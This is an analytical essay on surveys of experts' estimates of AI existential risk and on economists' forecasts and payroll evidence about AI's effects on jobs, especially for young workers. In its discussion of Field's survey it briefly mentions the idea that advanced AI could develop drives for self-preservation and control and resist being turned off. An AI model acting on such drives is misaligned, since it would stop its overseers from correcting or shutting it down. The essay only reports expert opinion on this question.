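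Surveys of safety specialists can also disagree. In 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are known for their pessimism, contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. In 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed people in AI safety and governance. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that these people had already dedicated their careers to the problem. The 75 respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though that question also covered the misuse of AI.

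MIRI staff's answers account for at most part of the gap. MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in the 2021 survey and one of 43 in the 2020 survey. But leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer lowers the 2021 median only from 30% to 26%. The survey format may have mattered more. The 2021 survey let people write any number, while the 2020 survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

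### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts what they knew about AI safety as well as what they believed. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS conference papers, along with about 100 PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the project. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111.

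Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety:

| Idea | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to want the same things along the way, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
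| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Not knowing a term also doesn't prove much, since 41% of these machine-learning experts had at most heard of Markov random fields, a concept from their own field. People can also have the idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents didn't know the term, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

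Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The first camp tends to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own (37% of all respondents agreed), that people can always turn them off (35%), and that catastrophic risks are overstated (43%). The second expects AI systems to have a drive to preserve themselves and believes technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%).

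The camps are less distinct than this suggests. Field found them by checking which answers were correlated, and answers can be correlated even when most people are somewhere in the middle. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both statements, assuming the same people rated both. These views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to take it seriously.

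People who knew more about safety were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

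A handful of safety researchers could produce most of that correlation. Field puts them at 9.3% of the sample, but the published occupational shares fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would mean there were only eight of them. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose their familiarity with instrumental convergence was two standard deviations above everyone else's, and that familiarity and concern were unrelated within each group. If $p$ is the safety researchers' share of the sample, and $d_F$ and $d_S$ are the gaps in familiarity and scepticism, the correlation would be:

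$$r = p(1-p)\,d_F\,d_S \approx 0.093 \times 0.907 \times 2 \times (-1.4) \approx -0.24$$

The figure of two standard deviations is a guess, and 1.5 would give about −0.18. But the calculation shows that Field's correlation might arise mostly because safety researchers both know about safety and worry about it. Recalculating the correlation for the academics alone would show whether any of it remains.

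Some sceptics also raised objections that more reading might not resolve. One respondent doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI, and another objected to forecasting AI by extending past trends.

### Does studying the risk make people worry?

Selection into AI safety work can create a large gap between specialists and other AI researchers even if nobody changes their mind. For example, among 1,000 AI researchers, 100 might put the risk at 30% and the other 900 at 3%. If a fifth of the worried group and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the new field has 20 worried members and nine unworried ones, so its median is 30%. The median among the remaining researchers is 3%. The gap would grow if specialists who stopped worrying left for other work. Selection could also lower the median estimate among ordinary AI researchers, since people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid building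 it.

The other explanation is that the arguments for AI risk are stronger than they look to outsiders, so people who study them become more concerned. AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates (a median of 9%, against 5%), which fits both explanations. Grace and colleagues say they aren't sure how to interpret such differences, because concern may have led people to think about the subject.

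Studying AI risk doesn't make everyone worry about it. After the persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster still put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the sceptics in its follow-up project barely changed their views. But the organisers had chosen those sceptics for their scepticism, so we may not be able to infer much from them about how an ordinary researcher would respond to the same material.

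The best way to tell whether selection or knowledge explains the gap is to question people before they study AI risk and follow them for years, including those who lose interest. If selection explains it, future specialists should already be more worried than their colleagues when first questioned. If knowledge explains it, they should start out similar and grow more worried as they learn. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could provide stronger evidence by assigning places by lottery and comparing the applicants who got in with those who didn't, because chance alone would then decide who studied the subject.

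Researchers have tried parts of this:

- *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes 49 researchers who answered surveys in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast for human-level AI seemed to move from 2062 to 2076, but there was no significant change within individuals. This was a test of views on timing, and it didn't track what people had studied in between.
- Vael Gates, in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, describes interviewing 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and presenting arguments for AI risk. Five to six months later, 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted again replied, and 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The follow-up question didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, and there was no comparison group.
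- Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Attitudes shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for years of study.

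There is some evidence that exposure to the arguments changes minds, but none of it comes close to explaining a gap between 5% and 25%. Even a perfect experiment would leave it unclear whether students who became more concerned had learned something true or had just heard one side more often, because much of the writing on AI risk is by people who are worried about it.

### An audience at Harvard

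A public event at Harvard in March 2026 is a small example of both selection and persuasion. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people came, and 89 answered a survey both before and after.

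Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band before Soares had said a word. Afterwards it was in the 60–80% band. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because 61% of people chose the same band both times. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people had already heard about the subject:

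| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, the more knowledgeable people were no more worried than the others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern, because everyone had chosen to attend, and newcomers who choose to attend an evening event on human extinction are probably more worried than most newcomers. By the end, people with less prior knowledge tended to give higher estimates than people with more.

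Kestin and Soares ran the study themselves. Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The second survey came right after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

The effect of selection is easier to see in another question, because three groups responded to the same 2023 statement, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% agreed, so two groups connected with the same university differed by more than 50 percentage points. AI advanced a great deal between the surveys, which may account for part of the difference. Undergraduates who had taken a class in AI were more likely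 to agree than those who hadn't, but they had chosen the class, so it is again unclear whether taking it changed their views.

### Individual P(doom) figures

Selection is strongest in the lists of famous people's P(doom) figures published in the press. Axios lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who calls any such number a wild guess, considers doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Field cites an earlier figure of 99% from Yampolskiy, which implies a 1% chance of avoiding doom, a hundred times the 0.01% implied by his later figure.

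These people aren't all estimating the same thing. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", which needn't mean extinction. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That is much more alarming than a 10% chance of a broader disaster with no deadline.

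These names are not a sample from a defined population, so there is no response rate and no way to check who is missing. People get onto such lists because they are famous, volunteered a number or gave a startling one. Hubinger's number made headlines after a colleague had publicly resigned over the same danger. Averaging the list doesn't help, because one person can change the result substantially. The five people Axios names average about 30%, or 13% without Yampolskiy, using midpoints for ranges such as Hinton's 10–20% and counting LeCun as zero.

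## Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on jobs

Economists who forecast growth and employment are at least predicting the same thing, because the US government regularly publishes figures for both, whereas people who quote a P(doom) often have different outcomes in mind. In a March 2026 study, Karger and colleagues asked five groups about the American economy in 2030 and 2050: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They call the company staff and policy researchers "AI experts".

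The team looked for three kinds of economist and ended up with 24 who write or speak about the economics of AI, 43 who study growth and technological change, and two from the third group, famous economists such as Nobel laureates. The team contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds. Only 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 26 of those didn't meet the study's criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, and the pay of $100 an hour was probably too low to attract many Nobel laureates.

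The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only 35% were in North America. Karger and colleagues weighted the participants' answers by experience and continent, which changed the growth forecasts a little and made the long-range forecasts of labour-force participation noticeably more extreme.

Respondents gave unconditional forecasts, which reflected whatever AI progress they expected. They also forecast the same quantities assuming that AI progress by 2030 would match LEAP's slow, moderate or rapid scenario.

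### Fast AI and ordinary growth

The average economist put the chance of moderate progress at 47.4% and of rapid progress at 14.0%, or 61.4% together. (Strictly, these are forecasts of which scenario a panel of experts would pick as the best match.) But the economists' overall growth forecasts are close to the recent trend. These are their medians:

| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
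|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output (GDP) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

Economists who expected ordinary growth most often cited the slow spread of new technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity much. The economists also mentioned ageing, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. The survey displayed past data prominently, which may have drawn respondents' forecasts towards the past trend.

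Their forecast of 2.5% for the next few years is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts in the study's comparison, most of which are around 2%. If AI progress is slow, the economists expect 2.0%. So they seem to expect AI to add about half a percentage point a year.

The study's abstract gives the growth that "experts" expect by 2050 if AI progress is rapid as around 4%, a figure that combines economists with AI experts. The economists' median is 3.5%, compared with 5.3% for AI experts, 4.0% for superforecasters and 4.5% for the public. Even in this rapid scenario, the combined forecast is close to the 4.06% that American growth averaged from 1951 to 1973, and far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

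The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. For labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a range of about 45% to 61%, with a 10% chance that it would be even lower.

### Where the ten million jobs come from

Karger and colleagues attribute "roughly half" of the fall in participation from 62% to 55% to AI, and equate this with around 10 million lost jobs. They get there by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which the economists expect 59.2%:

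$$59.2\% - 55.0\% = 4.2 \text{ points}, \qquad 0.042 \times 270 \text{ million adults} \approx 11 \text{ million people}$$

The 4.2 points are 60% of the seven-point fall, which the study rounds down to about half. It attributes the other 2.8 points to ageing and other causes.

The 10 million figure applies only if progress is rapid, which the average economist thinks is unlikely. The economists' overall forecast is 58.3%, which is 0.9 points below the slow scenario, or about 2.4 million people by the same arithmetic. "Lost jobs" is also imprecise, because people who leave the labour force may have given up looking for work or may have retired early because they could afford to. The economists expect the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050 with rapid progress and about $92,000 with slow progress, adjusted for inflation.

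The slow scenario may not be a good guide to a world without AI either. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects labour force participation of about 62.1% in the late 2040s. The economists' forecast for slow AI progress is almost three points lower, so they must be more pessimistic about ageing or already be counting some effect of AI.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

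Two people can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about AI, or because they disagree about what AI will do to the economy. Here are two imaginary disputes between the same pair:

| Dispute | Person | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | Ann | 80% | 5% | 2% | 4.4% |
| | Ben | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2.6% |
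| About the economy | Ann | 50% | 7% | 2% | 4.5% |
| | Ben | 50% | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |

The economists' overall growth forecasts are about two points apart whether they disagree about AI or about the economy. If they disagree only about how fast AI will progress, their forecasts will match once they learn how fast it has progressed. If they disagree about the economy, their forecasts would be four points apart after they learned that AI had progressed rapidly.

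Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Karger and colleagues therefore split the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts. $Y$ is the outcome, $R$ is whether progress is rapid, and $I$ is a forecaster picked at random:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid R,I)]}_{\text{own doubt about outcomes}}+\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid R,I]\mid R)]}_{\text{disagreement about outcomes}}+\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid R]\mid I)]}_{\text{own doubt about AI}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[E[Y\mid R]\mid I])}_{\text{disagreement about AI}}$$

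"Outcomes" here means what happens to the economy at a given speed of AI progress. The economists' answers gave these shares:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own doubt about outcomes | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own doubt about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The economists disagree with one another almost entirely about outcomes. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

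The study's conclusion that experts disagree mostly about the effects of highly capable AI is slightly overstated. Its calculation includes disagreement within the slow and moderate scenarios, which supplies 32 of the 39.7 percentage points for participation in 2050. In those scenarios, economists can also disagree about retirement or immigration, which have little to do with AI. Only about seven points come from disagreement about the rapid scenario, partly because it gets so little weight. That is still far more than the 0.2 points from disagreement about AI progress, so the study's comparison between the two holds.

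Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who assume "rapid" progress may imagine different AI systems. Some of the disagreement between those two people about the economy would then be disagreement about AI.

LEAP gave its own panel a short version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on that panel put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice the figure in the main study. But both groups of economists forecast 55% participation in 2050 if progress is rapid, and their growth forecasts were similar.

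### Replaced tasks and new work

Suppose AI takes over half the work of a firm's ten accountants. If the firm has the same number of clients as before, it needs only five accountants. But accounting has become cheaper, so the firm may attract more clients. With twice as many clients, all ten accountants keep their jobs, and with three times as many, the firm needs fifteen. Economists who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about how many clients the firm will gain.

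The accountants may also move to work that doesn't exist yet. Prominent American economists made this point several times in their comments on a poll by the Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school. Eric Maskin of Harvard was sure many jobs would go but thought nobody yet knew how many new ones would appear. Chad Syverson of Chicago expected serious losses in some occupations but thought obstacles to adoption and other offsetting effects would soften the overall impact.

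Earlier machines didn't cause lasting mass unemployment, which supports optimism about AI, but they left plenty of tasks that people could do better. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as firms invent them, those tasks won't necessarily create jobs for people. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey still expected people to find work that AI wouldn't take over. They forecast that, with rapid AI progress, care and service jobs would grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while manual and industrial jobs would shrink from 13% to 8%. Their forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to AI exposure scores.

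In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) notes that people who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra output would be for. One possible answer is that the owners of AI would buy or invest most of it. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. Berger expects a great deal of disruption, spread over years and probably decades, but no lasting mass unemployment.

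### From 0.07 points of growth to 20% unemployment

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. His method is roughly to take the share of the economy's output that comes from tasks AI can profitably do, and multiply it by the average saving on those tasks. For illustration, a 5% share and a 14% saving would give:

$$0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.7\% \text{ in total, or about } 0.07 \text{ points a year for ten years}$$

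Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. The estimate is small because he judged that most of the tasks exposed to AI were worth little or were ones AI couldn't yet do reliably.

The estimate is also very sensitive to those judgements. A 20% share and a 40% saving would give 0.8 points a year. Among the estimates that Karger and colleagues review, Filippucci, Gal and Schief get 0.25–0.6 points, and Aghion and Bunel get 0.5–1.3, with more generous assumptions about adoption and which tasks are worth automating. AI can do much longer tasks now than in 2024, so Acemoglu's share is probably too low for today's systems. None of these estimates includes AI speeding up research, which produces the explosive growth in models that predict it.

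AI could displace many workers even if it raises productivity only a little. A firm may replace workers with AI that is only slightly cheaper, and then save too little to expand or cut its prices. Acemoglu told the Clark Center that AI would displace customer service staff and many other service workers.

Industry leaders have given much more alarming forecasts. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, though he also expected enormous new wealth. In a paper on the debate, the Carnegie Endowment puts Amodei, Altman and Korinek among "the alarmed" and Acemoglu among "the patient". It reduces their disagreement to when AI will do many tasks reliably, how many new jobs will appear, and how quickly.

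The economists' unemployment forecasts look nothing like Amodei's. Their median for 2030 is 5%, or 6% if progress is rapid, and the AI experts' median reaches only 8% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. But the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Erik Hurst, another of the Clark Center's economists, commented that technologies which displace workers have historically reduced participation instead of raising unemployment. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of all adults in work, which is participation multiplied by one minus the unemployment rate:

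| | Participation | Unemployment | Adults in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 62% | 4.2% | 59% |
| Economists, 2030, overall | 61.0% | 5% | 58% |
| Economists, 2030, if rapid | 59.3% | 6% | 56% |
| Amodei, low end | 62% (assumed) | 10% | 56% |
| Amodei, high end | 62% (assumed) | 20% | 50% |
| Economists, 2050, if rapid | 55.0% | 6% | 52% |

This calculation is rough, because it multiplies medians and assumes that participation wouldn't fall in Amodei's case. Part of the decline that the economists forecast also comes from ageing. Even so, their forecast for 2030 with rapid progress is about as bad for employment as the low end of Amodei's warning. They differ from him mainly because they think rapid progress is unlikely and expect the worst of the decline to take decades.

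Events so far look more like the economists' overall forecast than Amodei's. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, November 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs considered the wave delayed and expected another year of little hiring or firing. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so he could still be right.

### Newer polls

The Clark Center's May 2026 poll partly makes up for the shortage of famous economists in the March study. The center asked economists whether AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, with answers weighted by confidence. The economists were more worried about pay. More than half agreed that AI would hurt the earning potential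 of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and 13% disagreed.

In July, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, surveyed 120 economists and labour-market experts, although only 70 to 100 answered several of the AI questions. Just over half (52%) thought AI would hold employment back at least slightly in the coming year, while 35% expected a net gain and 13% no effect. They put software development near the top of their lists of both the biggest losers and the biggest winners. On average they forecast unemployment of 4.4% in mid-2027, so they seem to expect the drag to be small. But 61% had become more worried over the past year about AI displacing college-educated workers.

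The same month, hundreds of economists signed a statement saying "we must act now" on AI's economic impact. Fortune (2026) describes the statement as a demand for better measurement by people who admit they can't yet see what is happening.

### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

Karger and colleagues also asked which policies the United States should adopt. Economists and the public mostly agreed about helping displaced workers, but not about guaranteeing everyone a job:

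| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Longer and more generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Guaranteed federal job paying at least $15 an hour | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The two groups' economic forecasts are too similar to explain a gap of more than 40 points on the job guarantee. Economists expected the guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy in the survey, so doubts about whether it would get people into work don't explain the gap either. They expected the basic income to lower participation because some people would choose to work less, and they disliked the 15% sales tax that would fund it.

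The survey asked for these opinions without specifying how fast AI would progress. An economist who opposes a basic income today might support one if a tenth of the workforce lost their jobs. Some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, and several doubted that retraining could keep up if AI learned new work faster than people. The Carnegie Endowment recommends trying out training programmes and wage insurance now, because they would be useful under a wide range of forecasts.

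## US payroll records and the employment of young workers

Most of the economists' forecasts concern 2030 or 2050, but payroll records already cover more than three years since the release of ChatGPT. The best-known study of these records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They first circulated it in August 2025, and their August 2026 revision adds data up to June 2026. In the revision, employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations.

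The records come from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. The team kept only full-time staff under 70 at firms with records for every month since January 2021, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. ADP helps fund the lab where the team works. The raw records are confidential, but the team publishes monthly results by occupation.

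### How an occupation gets its exposure score

The main exposure scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started with a database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. There were three possible ratings:

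- E0: a language model wouldn't save that much time
- E1: a chatbot alone could do it
- E2: a chatbot alone couldn't, but extra software built on a language model could

An occupation's score, called β, is the share of its tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2, because firms would have to invest in the extra software first. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, three rated E1 and four rated E2, its score is:

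$$\beta = 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

In the real scores, an occupation's core tasks count twice as much as its supplementary ones.

Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that their raters knew language models better than they knew the jobs. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on only about two-thirds of tasks. Barbers received a fairly high score, which is hard to believe.

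Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the GPT-4 ratings to sort occupations into five groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Warehouse labourers, cleaners, home health aides |
| 2 | Nursing assistants, waiters, cashiers |
| 3 | Registered nurses, truck drivers, shop assistants |
| 4 | Lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers |
| 5 (most exposed) | Software developers, accountants, customer service staff, chief executives |

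Chief executives are in the most exposed group because AI could speed up much of their work, not because firms are about to replace them. But the results don't depend much on this score. With five alternative measures, young people's employment in the most exposed group still fell by 10–13%.

### The six findings

1. There is no sign of economy-wide job loss from AI. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.
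2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen 19% behind their peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35–49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.
3. The gap has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025.
4. Firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. They aren't losing or dismissing more of them.
5. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them.
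6. Base pay has changed little in exposed occupations compared with others.

The fifth finding uses Anthropic's records of how people use its chatbot, Claude. Asking Claude to format a document counts as automation, while asking it to explain something or check your work counts as complementary use. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of automation. The effect shrank with age and almost disappeared among workers over 50. Complementary use had no such effect on young workers and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

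This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it's hard to see why something like high interest rates would particularly affect young people in occupations where Claude does the work itself. But the data on Claude use match conversations to occupations by task, so a student's accounting homework could count as accounting work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Older workers also have tacit knowledge, picked up through practice. In line with this, the Dallas Fed reports rising wages in AI-exposed occupations that reward experience. However, the link between codified knowledge and slow growth in young people's employment is no longer significant once Brynjolfsson's team accounts for how many graduates work in each occupation.

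The pay finding is less informative than it looks because base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in these occupations. Firms are also often slow to change salaries.

### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives:

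$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81$$

For every 1,000 young people who worked in exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 890. If employment in those occupations had grown as fast as in the rest, there would be 1,100. Employment is therefore 81% of what it would have been, a shortfall of 19%. Only 110 of the 210-worker shortfall is an actual fall in employment. The other 100 are workers the exposed occupations would have added if they had grown at the same rate as the rest.

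The calculation also counts young people twice if they work in a less exposed occupation instead of an exposed one. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 50 who would have gone into customer service become nursing assistants instead. The totals are now 950 and 1,050, a shortfall of 9.5%, although only 5% of the exposed group moved and nobody is out of work. We don't know how many people switched this way, but total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. The 19% is therefore not the share of young people who lost their jobs to AI.

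### The earlier figures of 13% and 16%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a 13% decline, using data to July 2025, and raised the figure to 16% in the November 2025 version of the study. The 19% figure uses a different measure, so it is not directly comparable with either. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown by four percentage points.

The two older figures come from comparing young workers in the most and least exposed groups within the same firms. If a software company stops hiring altogether, that affects all its occupations and largely drops out of the comparison. The new measure doesn't account for which firm people work for. It is simpler, and the team prefers it because it needs no modelling choices, but it can't separate problems specific to an occupation from problems at the firms that employ its workers.

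The older measure has also weakened. The team corrected how it matches job titles to exposure scores, filled in missing occupations and added newer data. These are the within-firm changes for 22–25-year-olds, relative to the least exposed group, in log points (close to percentages for changes of this size):

| Exposure group | August 2025 version | August 2026 revision, same method |
|---|---|---|
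| 5 (most exposed) | −11.7 | −5.3 |
| 4 | −10.5 | −12.8 |

The estimate for the most exposed group has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the next group has held up. With looser rules for including firms, both declines are significant, at about 7 and 11 log points. So there is still some evidence of a decline within firms, but less reason to trust the original 13% estimate.

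### Rival explanations

Critics quickly proposed other causes. Fortune lists interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and noise from the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by comparing occupations that were similar in the relevant respect. The table gives the difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records since 2018:

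| Adjusting for | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 |

American interest rates started rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that it is a mistake to blame AI for the decline, and they suggest testing for the effect of interest rates. Adjusting for rates makes almost no difference, because the jobs most sensitive to them are in fields such as construction, where AI exposure is low. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But the scores used to measure sensitivity to rates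 come from before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

**Overhiring in technology.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. In a slightly larger sample, the unadjusted difference is 19.3 points. It falls to 19.0 when all computer occupations are left out and to 16.6 when technology firms are left out, so technology can't explain most of the gap. These results also make it unlikely that the main cause is a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive.

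**Remote work.** Firms may avoid hiring juniors whom they would have to train over video calls. The gap remains after both adjustments for remote work, and it also appears in jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could and got the opposite result from the ADP data. Until someone explains why the two datasets give different results, remote work remains a serious possible explanation for the gap.

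The study does not measure offshoring directly. Its closest test covers jobs that can't be done from home, which are also hard to do from another country. The results suggest that offshoring isn't the full explanation, but they don't show how much it contributed in occupations such as programming and customer service.

Accounting for degrees halves the gap, from 18 points to 9.1, and the remaining gap is only weakly significant. Employers may be less willing to hire graduates whose education suffered in the pandemic, which would reduce graduate employment with or without AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. The team therefore treats 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. A gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so education is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

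A general hiring slump could explain the gap. American firms have been hiring and firing little, which is hardest on people looking for a first job. Exposed jobs more often need a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would hit that age group harder in those jobs even if AI had no effect. The team replies that the gap also appears among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree.

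**Trends before ChatGPT.** An earlier study of unemployment risk found that exposed occupations were already deteriorating in early 2022. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed group pulled 13 points ahead of the least exposed group by mid-2020, then lost those gains by November 2022. The decline continued for about another 17 points. This is a good argument against a simple return to normal after a pandemic boom, because that decline should have stopped once the gains were gone. A slower trend with some other cause is still possible.

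The timing after November 2022 also fits poorly with the AI explanation. According to the Economic Innovation Group, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accept this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, saying that the within-firm decline became significant only in 2024 and that other factors probably caused some of the earlier fall. The later timing fits the spread of AI better, but it depends on the within-firm estimates, which have since weakened for the most exposed group.

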